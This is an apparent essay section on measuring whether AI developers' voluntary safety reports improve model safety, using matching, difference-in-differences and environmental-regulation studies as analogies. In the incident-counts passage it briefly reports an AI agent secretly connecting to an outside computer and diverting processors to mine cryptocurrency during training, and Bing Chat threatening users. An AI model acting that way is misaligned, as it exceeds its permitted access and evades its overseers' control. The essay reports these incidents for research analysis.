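Capability can also make a model more dangerous at the same refusal rate. If two models each comply with 10% of requests for help with a cyberattack, the one that gives working instructions is the greater risk, even though their refusal rates are the same. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from each of four leading models under identical conditions.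 Cost has the advantage of being continuous, but four models are too few to compare publishers with non-publishers. A later section covers common tests run by governments, including tests of DeepSeek's models.

### Incident counts

Counts of real accidents and misuse avoid the artificiality of benchmarks, but they include only incidents that someone notices and makes public. Developers differ in how hard they look for incidents and how much they disclose. If a publisher has 10 serious incidents a year and 6 become public, while a non-publisher has 20 and 4 become public, the publisher appears to have 50% more incidents when it actually has half as many.

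On 30 July 2026, Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. A similar breach at Google happened in May, but Google confirmed it only in September, after a press report. A researcher who counted the organisations publicly known to have been breached at the end of August would have found three for Anthropic and none for Google.

The incident list in the Future of Life Institute's index, which stops at 3 June 2026, has the same weakness. Alibaba is listed because of an AI agent that, during training, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall caught the activity, and the company's researchers described it in a paper. If they hadn't, Alibaba might have had no entry. DeepSeek is listed because an outside security firm, Wiz, found one of its databases open to anyone on the internet,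 with more than a million records that included users' chats. DeepSeek never replied to Wiz. Other companies say little even after an incident becomes public. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on its Bing Chat assistant, which threatened some users in 2023.

Comparing each company with its own past corrects for differences in reporting habits only if those habits stay fixed, and publishing may change them. A developer that starts to write safety reports may also start to monitor its models more closely, so its recorded incidents could rise while the true number falls.

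Counting only incidents that outsiders discover, such as those behind lawsuits, reduces the developer's influence on the figures but favours companies that few consumers use. The index lists wrongful-death suits over chatbots against OpenAI and Google, which serve the general public, and none against Mistral. A fair rate would divide incidents by usage, but Reuel and colleagues point out that reliable usage figures for closed models are hard to get.

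### Expert grades

A panel of experts can grade any company, so expert grades seem to solve the problem of missing data. For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six domains. Each company's overall score is the average of its six domain grades, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 (a C+), followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01), Meta (1.32), Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

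Companies earn marks for disclosure in most of the domains, so these scores would follow roughly this order whether or not publishing made companies safer.

| Domain | What the experts grade | Does disclosure itself earn marks? |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Published system prompts and behaviour rules, voluntary codes, replies to the institute's survey | Yes, directly |
| Safety frameworks | The content of the company's published framework | Yes; the four companies without one got D− or F |
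| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | Largely; experts learn of most tests from system cards and the survey |
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | Partly; one indicator is whether the whistleblowing policy is public |
| Existential safety | Strategy and research on extreme risks, internal monitoring | Partly; published plans and papers count |
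| Current harms | Benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, incidents, military use | Least, though openness about incidents counts |

The overall scores of Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud differ by 1.14 points, but current harms can account for no more than 0.1 of that. Google got a C in that domain and Alibaba a C−, which are at most 0.6 points apart under the institute's grade boundaries, and each domain counts for a sixth of the total. The rest of the gap comes from domains in which disclosure earns marks. Google may well have better safety practices than Alibaba, but the overall scores don't show how much better. The institute acknowledges that its reliance on public information makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

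Correlating the overall score with whether a company publishes system cards would therefore be partly circular. Using only the grade for current harms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because every expert received the full file on each company, and a good impression from a thorough system card could influence the grade for harms. A researcher also cannot recalculate the scores without the disclosure items, because the experts chose their own weights within each domain and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

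In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. A company that releases its weights can hardly do that. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. A different panel might have weighted, say, military contracts and benchmark scores differently, though this doesn't make the experts' grades wrong.

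### What a usable outcome requires

One independent team should send the same private set of requests to every model, without needing the developer's permission. If permission were required, non-publishers could opt out of the test just as they opt out of publishing. People or software should score the answers without knowing which company's model produced them, so that a reputation for openness cannot affect the scores.

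The team should test the version described in a publisher's system card or, for a non-publisher, the version on sale at the same point after release. The Future of Life Institute's index mixes versions, pairing an expert assessment of xAI's risk testing for Grok 4.1 with benchmark scores for Grok 4.3. The settings should match what customers get. Where possible, a second run without filters would show whether a difference comes from the model or from the safeguards around it.

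The result should be a number rather than a grade, and the test needs enough requests to detect a plausible effect. With 100 independent requests per model, the difference between harmful compliance rates of 10% and 15% has a standard error of about 4.7 points, nearly as large as the difference. With 1,000 requests per model, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. These standard errors cover only the uncertainty in comparing two models, and adding requests does not increase the number of developers.

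The same team should also measure how often each model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. It should measure each model's capability too, since a researcher could otherwise mistake a more capable model for a more carefully trained one.

Researchers should choose their main outcome before they see the results. Alibaba, Z.ai and Anthropic each come first on at least one of the four benchmarks in the table above, so a researcher who chose afterwards could make any of the three look safest.

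## How are publishers compared with a matched peer group?

Once an independent team has measured every model in the same way, a researcher knows each publisher's harmful compliance rate but not the rate the publisher would have had without its report. The researcher can estimate that missing rate from a matched peer group, made up of non-publishers that resembled the publisher before it published.

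The crudest peer group is the whole industry. The eight hypothetical developers in the first table average 25% and the four publishers average 10%, so publishers look 15 points safer than the industry. This is only half the raw gap of 30 points, because half of the companies in the industry average are themselves publishers. In general,

Publishers' average − industry average = (1 − p) × raw gap

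where p is the share of developers that publish. As more companies publish, this figure shrinks towards zero even if reports work as well as ever. Leaving publishers out of the benchmark solves that problem but brings back the raw gap, selection bias included.

### Choosing the peers

Matching starts with a list of confounders, the traits that affect both the choice to publish and the outcome. The researcher records each trait as it stood before publication and then looks for non-publishers with similar values. In exact matching, the values must be identical. The researcher sorts developers into groups that share every listed trait, compares publishers with non-publishers inside each group, and averages the differences:

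Exact-matching estimate = Σₓ (n₁ₓ / n₁) × [Avg(Y among publishers in group x) − Avg(Y among non-publishers in group x)]

Here Y is the observed rate, n₁ₓ is the number of publishers in group x, and n₁ is the total number of publishers. Size is the only trait in the table. The large publishers (A, B and C) average 8% and the large non-publisher (E) has a rate of 13%, a difference of −5 points. Among small developers, the publisher (D) has a rate of 16% and the non-publishers average 49%, a difference of −33 points. Three of the four publishers are large, so the estimate is ¾ × (−5) + ¼ × (−33) = −12 points.

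The estimate depends heavily on the weights. Weighting the two groups equally would give −19, and weighting them by the number of non-publishers would give −26. Only weighting by the number of publishers gives the effect of publishing on the companies that chose to publish.

Few developers are identical on several traits at once, and a trait like training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) hardly ever takes the same value twice. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each publisher i with the most similar non-publisher, m(i):

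Nearest-neighbour estimate = (1 / n₁) × Σᵢ [Yᵢ − Yₘ₍ᵢ₎]

The researcher has to decide what "most similar" means. Suppose a publisher trained its model with 10²⁶ operations. One candidate used 8 × 10²⁵ but came out ten months earlier, and another used 3 × 10²⁵ and came out one month earlier. The first is closer in compute and the second in date. Researchers commonly divide each difference by the trait's standard deviation before combining them. If the standard deviations are half a power of ten for compute and five months for date, the distances are about 2.0 and 1.1, so the second candidate is the match.

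One non-publisher can be matched to several publishers. In the table, E is the only large non-publisher, so it is matched to A, B and C and makes up three quarters of the comparison. If a faulty test overstated E's rate by 4 points, the estimate would be off by 3 points.

With many traits, researchers often combine them into a propensity score, the probability that a developer with traits x publishes:

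e(x) = Pr(P = 1 | X = x)

They usually estimate it with a regression and then pair developers with similar scores, using the nearest-neighbour formula. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed in 1983 that matching on the true score balances all the traits that went into it. Another option is to keep every non-publisher and give each a weight of w = e(x) / [1 − e(x)]:

Weighted estimate = Avg(Y among publishers) − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

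where j runs over the non-publishers. Three of the four large developers publish, so their score is ¾ and E gets a weight of 3. One of the four small developers publishes, so their score is ¼ and F, G and H get a weight of ⅓ each. The weighted average for non-publishers is 22%, and the estimate is again 10 − 22 = −12.

Two developers can have the same score for different reasons. A small company selling to hospitals and a large one selling to the public might both have a 50% chance of publishing. Such mismatches tend to cancel out over hundreds of pairs but may not over five.

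The researcher has to check balance, meaning whether the publishers and their peers have similar traits after matching. The usual measure is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the trait's standard deviation, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be less than 0.1. In the table, 75% of publishers are large but only 25% of non-publishers are. After weighting, 75% of each group is large.

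Some publishers have no comparable non-publisher. If every developer above a certain size publishes, researchers have no similar company from which to estimate what those developers would have done without a report. They call this a lack of overlap and normally drop the unmatched publishers. The estimate then applies only to the remaining publishers, which may be the less interesting ones.

### Why the matched estimate is still wrong

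Matching recovers the effect on publishers only if, within each group of developers with the same traits, publishers and non-publishers would have had the same average rate without reports:

Avg(Y₀ among publishers with traits x) = Avg(Y₀ among non-publishers with traits x)

In other words, no unmeasured factor can affect both the choice to publish and the outcome. The large developers in the table meet this condition, since all four would have had 13% without a report. The small developers don't, because D would have had 21% without a report and its peers have 49%, a 28-point gap that publishing didn't cause. D is a quarter of the publishers, so the gap adds ¼ × (−28) = −7 points to the true effect of −5, which gives an estimate of −12.

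The balance check could not have revealed this problem, because the groups match perfectly on size. The researcher would need to know what made D unusual. Perhaps its founders had worked on safety at a larger company and hired a safety team before they released anything. If the researcher recorded which developers had such a team, and D was the only small developer with one, D would have no match and the researcher would have to drop it. The estimate would then be −5, for large developers only. It equals the effect on all four publishers only because D's report has the same effect as the others' in this example.

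Matching on more traits therefore makes the assumption more believable but leaves fewer usable peers. Researchers cannot prove the assumption true, however many traits they measure, but they can calculate how strong an unmeasured trait's influence would have to be to overturn a result, as a later section explains.

### Companies that reported their own violations

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy, under which it reduces or waives penalties for companies that promptly report their own violations, correct them and take steps to prevent a repeat. Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) recounts that companies had asked for protection after regulators fined firms for problems the firms had found through their own audits.

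In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether facilities that disclosed violations went on to pollute less. Earlier research had found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently paid them more attention, so comparing disclosers with all other facilities would have been misleading. Toffel and Short matched each discloser with non-disclosers in the same industry that had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two years before it disclosed. They dropped disclosers that had no match. This left 19,986 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed.

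The main outcome was the number of "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. Only some facilities have to report these, so the analysis covered 5,582 facilities. It followed them from two years before the disclosure to five years after, and compared changes at disclosers with changes at their peers.

Disclosers' releases fell by 20% relative to their peers' (p < 0.01). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 27%. The drop amounts to 0.35 fewer releases a year, compared with an average of 1.7 for facilities in the sample before the disclosure. The odds of having any release in a given year fell by 43%. Regulators also inspected disclosers 17% less often than their peers.

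The working paper then splits facilities into those with no violations or enforcement actions in the disclosure year or the two years before it, and those with at least one.

| Change relative to matched peers | Clean record | Poor record | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time releases | −23% (p < 0.01) | −7% (p = 0.35) | 0.06 |
| Inspections | −23% (p < 0.01) | No detectable change (p = 0.56) | 0.02 |

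Toffel and Short conclude that self-policing helped good facilities do better but didn't reform bad ones. The evidence that it didn't reform bad ones is weaker, because the interval around the −7% estimate for facilities with poor records runs from about −20% to +8%, which includes the average effect for the whole sample. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), concludes that firms that disclosed improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and its abstract doesn't mention a split by past record.

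An unmeasured change could still explain part of the result. If a facility hired a better environmental manager, that person might report old violations and repair the tanks. Spills would then have fallen even if the facility had reported no violations. Two facilities with identical inspection records could easily differ in this way. Facilities also report their own releases, so if inspections keep those reports accurate, fewer inspections could leave more releases unrecorded.

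The two groups may also differ in size. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compares 551 companies that used the Audit Policy with 551 that did not, and finds that large companies were more likely to use it. Toffel and Short did not match on size, but they adjusted the pollution estimates for the number of employees and for changes in production. Comparing each facility with its own past also removes the effect of any size difference that stays constant over time.

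The other study shows how much the choice of peer group can affect a result. It finds no evidence that inspections led companies to use the Audit Policy, contrary to the research Toffel and Short used to choose their traits. But its control group consists of companies caught breaking environmental law. Many had presumably been inspected, which would make a link between inspections and disclosure hard to detect.

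These results may not fully carry over to AI. Facilities disclosed specific violations to a regulator in return for lower penalties, and they also had to maintain regular internal audits. The 20% decline is the combined effect of the disclosure, the lower penalties and the audits. A developer that publishes a system card is disclosing to the public and makes no comparable commitment.

### Climate Wise and the 1605(b) registry

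Two US climate programs come closer to voluntary publication. The Department of Energy's registry, known as 1605(b) after a section of a 1992 law, was a public database where companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. The EPA's Climate Wise asked companies to estimate their emissions, pledge specific actions and report on their progress. In return, it offered public recognition and technical advice.

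Participants' own reports cannot show whether either program worked. Companies in the registry claimed to have cut direct emissions by 277 million metric tons in 2004. But they could choose their own baseline and report on single projects, so a company could claim a cut while its total emissions rose.

Pizer, Morgenstern and Shih (2011), in *The performance of industrial sector voluntary climate programs*, instead used confidential Census Bureau data on individual manufacturing plants. The Bureau collected energy spending figures from both participants and non-participants, so the outcome didn't depend on who chose to report. An earlier draft by Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007), *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, describes the method in detail. They linked participants to the census by name, and by postal code for individual plants. They linked 377 of the 671 Climate Wise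 participants, which owned 2,311 plants, and 83 of the 383 registry participants, which owned 1,791. Many of the participants they didn't link were electricity companies or other organisations outside manufacturing.

The census data covered more than 500,000 plants, but most were poor peers for the plants that joined. Measured by the average logarithm of shipments, Climate Wise plants were about 26 times as large as the typical plant. Morgenstern and colleagues therefore estimated each plant's chance of joining in a given year from its shipments, energy costs and growth, and in some versions also its industry and region. They paired each plant that joined with the non-participant whose chance was closest that year, and compared how the two plants' energy costs changed over the next one, two and three years. This produced between 298 and 1,004 pairs, depending on the program, fuel and period.

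Pizer and colleagues conclude that the programs changed spending on fuel and electricity by at most 10%, and probably by less than 5%. They found virtually no evidence of an effect on fuel costs. Plants in the registry cut their electricity costs by 4–8%, and the reduction lasted at least three years. Electricity costs at Climate Wise plants rose by 3–5%, but the increase disappeared after two years.

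Some of these results could be noise. The draft gives 36 median estimates for fuel and 36 for electricity, across both programs, three time horizons and six versions of the matching model. One of the fuel estimates and six of the electricity estimates are statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant estimates in each set of 36, so the fuel results look like chance, while the electricity results look like weak evidence of an effect. The estimates also share much of the same data, so the six significant electricity estimates don't independently confirm one another.

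Energy spending is also an imperfect measure of emissions. A plant that switches from coal to gas may pollute less without spending less. Many companies in the registry also belonged to other voluntary programs, which may partly explain the lower electricity costs.

The remaining selection bias could make the programs look better or worse than they are. *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs* (2008), a summary from the researchers' institute, Resources for the Future, points out that companies with more room to cut emissions are more likely to join. The census does not directly record how much room a company has, so if these companies would have made cuts anyway, the estimates overstate the programs' effects. Faster-growing plants were also more likely to join, and growth raises energy use. Morgenstern and colleagues suspect that they did not fully correct for this growth, which could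 explain why Climate Wise appeared to increase electricity costs.

### What to match AI developers on

A study of system cards could match on at least six traits, each of which might plausibly affect both publication and safety.

| Trait | Why it may be a confounder | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers with large budgets can afford both long reports and more safety work | Many companies keep the figure secret |
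| Capability | More capable models attract more scrutiny and may recognise harmful requests more reliably | Safety training can change capability scores |
| Release date | Reporting habits and safety techniques both change quickly | A model released a year earlier may belong to another generation |
| Open or closed weights | Open-weight developers cannot control the safeguards that users run | Tests must use comparable settings |
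| Customers | Businesses may ask for both documents and dependable safeguards | Many companies sell to businesses and consumers |
| Country | Laws and public expectations differ | Country may predict publication so well that no peers remain |

Exact matching on all six traits isn't feasible, because even two categories per trait give 64 combinations, and the 2025 Transparency Index scored just 13 companies. Toffel and Short could match on seven measures because they had thousands of facilities to choose from. A researcher studying AI would have to match on only two or three traits. Capability and release date are probably the best to start with, because they can affect a model's safety score directly and outsiders can observe both.

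Safety culture may matter more than anything in the table, but it is hard to measure from outside. To help distinguish a developer like D from its peers, a researcher could look for signs of it that predate the first report, such as published safety research or the number of safety staff.

### What not to match on

Matching on everything known about a developer can remove the effect being studied, because publishing may have changed some of those things. Suppose A added a filter to its model because it expected to publish its test results, and the filter lowered its harmful compliance rate from 13% to 8%. Suppose a large non-publisher added the same filter for other reasons and also has a rate of 8%. A researcher who compares only developers with the same filter will find no difference, although A's decision to publish lowered its rate by 5 points.

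Publishing could also have affected the number of safety tests a developer ran before release, the safety staff it hired to write the report, its recorded incidents, and any customers it gained afterwards, so the same problem arises with each of these.

A company that publishes on release day may have decided to do so a year earlier and trained the model differently as a result. Traits recorded the day before release would then already reflect the decision. Matching on the previous model's capability and safeguards avoids this problem, provided that the company hadn't yet decided to publish when it built that model. A company that has published since its first release has no such earlier model.

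Researchers sometimes break the rule deliberately. Morgenstern and colleagues matched plants partly on their growth in the years after joining a climate program. Elsewhere in the draft, where they use growth as a control, they call it "arguably endogenous", meaning that the program itself might have affected it. They thought the program was unlikely to have made factories grow, and that ignoring growth was the greater risk. That is reasonable for factories but would be harder to defend for AI developers, since a system card might win customers and so cause growth.

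### When peers copy publishers

Matching also assumes that non-publishers behave as they would have if the publishers had not published. This assumption fails if non-publishers learn from the publishers' reports. Suppose E reads A's system card, copies one of the safeguards it describes, and lowers its rate from 13% to 10%. The difference between the large publishers and E shrinks from −5 to −2 percentage points, so publishing looks less than half as effective as it was.

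Plants outside the climate registry could also have learned from it. According to Morgenstern and colleagues, the agency that ran the registry listed learning from peers' experience as one of its benefits. The database was public, and any outside plants that learned from it would have made the registry's effect look smaller.

Close matching may make the problem worse, because the developers most similar to a publisher build similar models for similar customers and so have the most to gain from reading its report. A less similar peer is less likely to copy the publisher but is also a poorer guide to what the publisher would have done without publishing. Researchers can look for copying by checking whether non-publishers adopted a specific safeguard soon after a card described it, and whether close rivals did so sooner than distant ones.

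Spillovers can also exaggerate the effect. Morgenstern and colleagues describe free riding, in which some companies make no effort while others' voluntary action prevents regulation. If system cards from a few developers persuaded lawmakers that no new rules were needed, the remaining developers might spend less on safety. Their rates would rise, and the gap between them and the publishers would widen even if the publishers' models were no safer than before.

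## What do comparisons over time add?

In the first table, the small publisher D would have had a lower harmful compliance rate than other small developers even without a report, and matching on size could not remove that difference. D's earlier models may also have been safer than its peers'. If so, a researcher could measure the difference before D published and subtract it from the difference afterward. Difference-in-differences does this for whole groups by subtracting the change in non-publishers' average rate from the change in publishers' average rate over the same period.

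Suppose that none of the eight developers published a report on its previous model, and that an independent team ran the same test on both generations.

| | Previous models | Current models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Non-publishers | 45% | 40% | −5 points |
| Gap | −25 points | −30 points | −5 points |

Difference-in-differences estimate = (10 − 20) − (40 − 45) = −5 points

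This equals the true effect. The method starts from the publishers' earlier 20% and subtracts the 5 points by which non-publishers improved, which gives the 15% that publishers would have had without reports. In general,

Difference-in-differences estimate = effect on publishers + (selection bias now − selection bias before)

No developer had published in the earlier period, so the whole gap of −25 points at that time was selection bias. The bias is still −25 points among the current models, so subtracting the earlier gap from the current one removes it. The subtraction removes the effect of any trait that shifts a developer's rate by the same amount in both periods, as a long-standing safety culture might. This works even if nobody can measure the trait, which gives the method an advantage over matching.

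The two biases cancel only if both groups' average rates would have changed by the same number of points had no one published reports. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. Under this assumption, publishers can start out much safer than non-publishers, but they can't improve faster for reasons unrelated to their reports.

### When publishers were already improving faster

Suppose the team also tested the preceding generation of models, in which publishers averaged 28% and non-publishers 50%. Between the first and second generations, publishers improved by 8 points and non-publishers by 5, so publishers were already improving by 3 points more before anyone published a report.

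If publishers had kept that lead without reports, their rate would have fallen by another 8 points, from 20% to 12%. Their actual rate is 10%, so the estimated effect is −2 points instead of −5.

It is impossible to tell from the six averages which estimate is right. The estimate of −5 is correct if publishers adopted a training technique one generation early and had nothing further to gain from it. If their larger safety teams instead produced bigger improvements each generation, the correct estimate is −2. Both explanations fit the averages, and they differ only on what publishers' current rate would have been without reports.

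The estimate also depends on whether changes are compared in points or in proportions. When two groups start at different levels, their rates cannot fall both by the same number of points and by the same proportion. Non-publishers' rate fell from 45% to 40%, or by a ninth. If publishers' rate would also have fallen by a ninth had they not published, it would now be about 17.8%, and the estimated effect would be −7.8 points.

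### The 33/50 program

In 1991 the EPA invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. More than 1,200 joined. Nobody enforced the targets, but participants had to file a plan, and *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that over 82% set specific goals.

Federal law already required both participants and non-participants in the program to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. The program therefore tested a voluntary pledge rather than voluntary publication. Because of the reporting requirement, researchers have figures for both groups from before and after the program began.

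Between 1990 and 1996, participants' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3% and non-participants' by 42.9%. A simple estimate of the program's effect is the difference, about 16 percentage points, or little more than a quarter of the participants' reduction.

Even that could overstate the program's effect, because companies had other reasons to cut releases. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) points out that an international treaty was phasing out two of the chemicals, that companies expected stricter rules on air pollution, and that the first Toxics Release Inventory figures had brought bad publicity. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, companies that featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters immediately approached the EPA and promised to improve. Difference-in-differences removes the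 influence of such events only if they affected both groups equally.

### Conflicting estimates

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and corrected for selection into the program. They credited it with a statistically significant decline in releases between 1991 and 1993. Vidovic and Khanna disputed this in 2007, after studying more industries over a longer period. They argued that the effect vanished once they accounted for cuts that companies had made before the program and for a downward trend that affected everyone. (These are two different Khannas: Madhu Khanna worked with Damon and with Bi, and Neha Khanna with Vidovic and with Zhang.)

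Gamper-Rabindran (2006) left out the two chemicals covered by the treaty and found reductions in some industries but not in others. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, used data on individual facilities and again attributed the decline to causes other than the program. But Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, found large reductions that continued after the program ended. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, found that the effect depended on how much a plant polluted.

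| Study | Who the study compares | Estimated effect on participants' releases |
|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical companies | Fall of less than 19%, according to Innes and Sam |
| Gamper-Rabindran | Facilities, counting every facility of a participating company as a participant | Fall in some industries only |
| Vidovic and Khanna's 2007 study | Companies in several industries | No effect after adjusting for trends and earlier cuts |
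| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturing companies | Fall by 1995 of over 45% of average 1990 releases |
| Bi and Khanna (preliminary draft) | 12,463 facilities | Annual rate of reduction 35% higher |
| Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study | 2,034 facilities, all owned by participating companies | Not statistically significant in two of three main models |
| Hoang and colleagues | About 20,000 facilities | Fall of up to 66% during the program |
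| Zhang and Khanna | Plants that joined in 1991 and plants that never joined | Average fall of 25% |

### Why the studies disagree

Including a general time trend is not enough to explain why the studies' results differ, because Innes and Sam also allowed for year-to-year changes and still found a large effect. The studies differ in several other ways.

One possible explanation is their definition of a participant. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its facilities joined. In Bi and Khanna's data, the participating companies owned 5,832 facilities, of which only 1,033 had joined. If those 1,033 cut their releases by an extra 30%, the others made no extra cut, and all the facilities were of similar size, a study that treated all 5,832 as participants would find an average effect of only about 5%. The published version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary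 33/50 program* (2012), finds a weaker effect when it uses company-level participation. The definition cannot be the whole explanation, because Innes and Sam used company-level data too.

The comparison group also affects what a study measures. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 126 facilities that had joined the EPA's program with 1,908 that had not but whose parent companies had. They reasoned that the EPA gave its public recognition to the company, so a facility gained nothing extra by making its own commitment. But a company could meet its pledge by cutting releases at any of its plants, so the program may have lowered releases at the comparison facilities as well. Vidovic and Khanna therefore tested whether a facility's own commitment made a further difference, which is a narrower question than whether the program worked.

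Its estimates are also imprecise. One of the three main models implies a fall of about 43%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 75% fall to a 29% rise. Another, which controls for government inspections, shows a statistically significant fall of about 57%. These results do not rule out a large effect. However, Vidovic and Khanna also found no significant effect in a larger sample of 8,583 facilities, including those of companies that had not joined. When they applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, they found weak evidence that participants' releases had increased.

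Some of the disagreement arises before any statistical modelling. Among the publicly owned companies in the 2011 study, participants cut their releases by 42.4% between 1991 and 1995, slightly less than the 43.6% cut by non-participants. Among all the companies in the EPA's records, participants cut theirs by 41.8%, 11 points more than the 30.4% cut by non-participants.

The choice of units can also change which group appears to be improving faster. Innes and Sam measured releases in pounds, weighted for toxicity. Between 1988 and 1990, before the program, the average participant in their sample cut about 188,000 weighted pounds and the average non-participant about 58,000. But participants were much larger polluters, and their cut was only 18.5% of their 1988 releases, compared with 35.5% for non-participants.

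This could inflate the estimated effect. If every company had cut its 1990 releases by 34%, the average participant's releases would have fallen by about 265,000 weighted pounds more than the average non-participant's. That difference, about 30% of the average participant's 1990 releases, would appear even if the program had no effect. Innes and Sam control for company size and correct for selection, which may remove some of this bias.

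### Enforcement and public pressure

Innes and Sam also examined why companies joined. The EPA said that participation would not affect enforcement, but companies may have expected gentler treatment. In the two years before the program, 42% of participants had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act, compared with 10% of non-participants. After adjusting for other traits, Innes and Sam estimated that facing an enforcement action made a company about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

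Regulators did treat companies that joined more gently. By 1995, participation had reduced inspections at a facility by an estimated 37% and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. This supports the enforcement motive, but it complicates the pollution estimates. A company that regulators have just caught may clean up anyway, like a developer that publishes after a scandal, and difference-in-differences would wrongly credit the program for the cleanup. But regulators may also have shifted their attention to the companies that stayed out. The share of non-participants' facilities inspected at least once in a given year rose from 25.4% before the program to 28.2% during it, while the participants' share fell from 32.3% to 30.2%. If the extra inspections made non-participants cut their releases, the comparison understates the program's effect.

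Zhang and Khanna offer a different explanation for the conflicting results. Joining a program improves a company's reputation, but it invites accusations of greenwashing if the company keeps polluting, and this risk grows with its emissions. A small polluter can therefore benefit from the better reputation without trying to cut emissions. Among plants that joined in 1991, those above a certain level of emissions released 55.3% less than they would have without joining, and those below it released 113.4% more. Studies with different mixes of large and small polluters would then find different average effects.

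The increase among small polluters is less certain than the reduction among large ones. When Zhang and Khanna included plants that joined later, plants below the threshold also cut their releases, though only by about a quarter as much as those above it. They also had to estimate the threshold from the same data. The later published version covers 8,670 plants. Penn State's *Public pressure influences whether companies reduce their environmental impact* reports that this version found reductions, relative to non-participants, only among major polluters.

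Hoang and colleagues also found that participants cut their releases of chemicals that the program did not target, by up to 27% during the program and up to 60% afterwards. They interpret this as a spillover, since a company that redesigns a process may reduce several pollutants at once. The cuts could also mean that participants were reducing pollution for reasons unrelated to the program. Researchers often check for bias using an outcome that the policy should not affect, but this check is hard to interpret when spillovers are plausible.

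In *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (2017), McGuire, Hoang and Prakash found that participants adopted more measures of nearly every kind, but the strongest effect was on treating waste after producing it, the method the EPA least preferred. Similarly, an AI developer that expects to publish a test score might add a filter to the model's output rather than retrain the model.

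Together, the studies suggest that participants would have made much of their reduction anyway. The evidence for an additional effect is strongest for large polluters, but the estimated size of that effect depends heavily on the sample and the method.

### A scheme that requires public reports

The European Union's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme (EMAS) is closer to voluntary publication. Plants that join must set their own targets for improvement and publish an annual report on their environmental performance, which outside auditors check. In *Do voluntary environmental programs reduce emissions?*, Kube, von Graevenitz and colleagues studied German manufacturers using official data for 1995 to 2014. They matched companies that had certified plants with similar companies that had none, then compared changes over time.

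They found no robust evidence that the companies reduced their energy use or carbon dioxide emissions relative to output, either before or after certification. The earlier period matters because a plant might clean up to produce a good first report. The companies also did not invest more in environmental protection. This result is a reason not to assume that regular, audited reports improve conduct, though the companies may have reduced forms of local pollution that the data did not cover.

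### Event studies, synthetic control and staggered adoption

An event-study plot shows the gap between publishers and non-publishers in each period, relative to the last period before publication. In the invented example, the gaps are −22, −25 and −30 points, so the plot would show +3, 0 and −5. If the groups had been moving in parallel, the first value would also have been close to zero. A flat line before publication makes the parallel-trends assumption more believable but doesn't prove it, because something other than the report could change when it is published. Researchers can also miss a problem when data are scarce. If the first value had a standard error of 4 points, they could not distinguish a 3-point difference from noise.

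Synthetic control is useful when only one developer starts to publish. The researcher builds a weighted average of non-publishers that reproduces the publisher's past results. Suppose the publisher's last two models before its first report had rates of 30% and 24%. One non-publisher had rates of 40% and 30%, and another had 20% and 18%, so an equal mix of the two also gives 30% and 24%. If their next models have rates of 26% and 14%, the mix predicts 20% for the publisher, and an actual rate of 15% implies an effect of −5 points. But two earlier models are too few to trust the match, because many unrelated companies could fit such a short history by chance. The method also fails if the publisher was always safer than every non-publisher, since no weighted average can be lower than its lowest component.

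Developers usually start publishing at different times, which researchers call staggered adoption. A standard regression uses early publishers as part of the comparison group for later ones, which can distort the estimate. Suppose publishing lowers a developer's rate by 5 points in the first generation and by 10 in the second, and nothing else changes. If a second developer starts publishing one generation after the first, its rate falls by 5 points, but the first developer's rate falls by another 5 at the same time. Comparing the two gives an estimated effect of zero. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each new publisher only with developers that have not yet published. Zhang and Khanna similarly exclude plants that joined 33/50 after 1991 from their main sample. Bi and Khanna found that only the 1991 joiners reduced their releases significantly, so combining early and late joiners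 would also have hidden a difference in effect.

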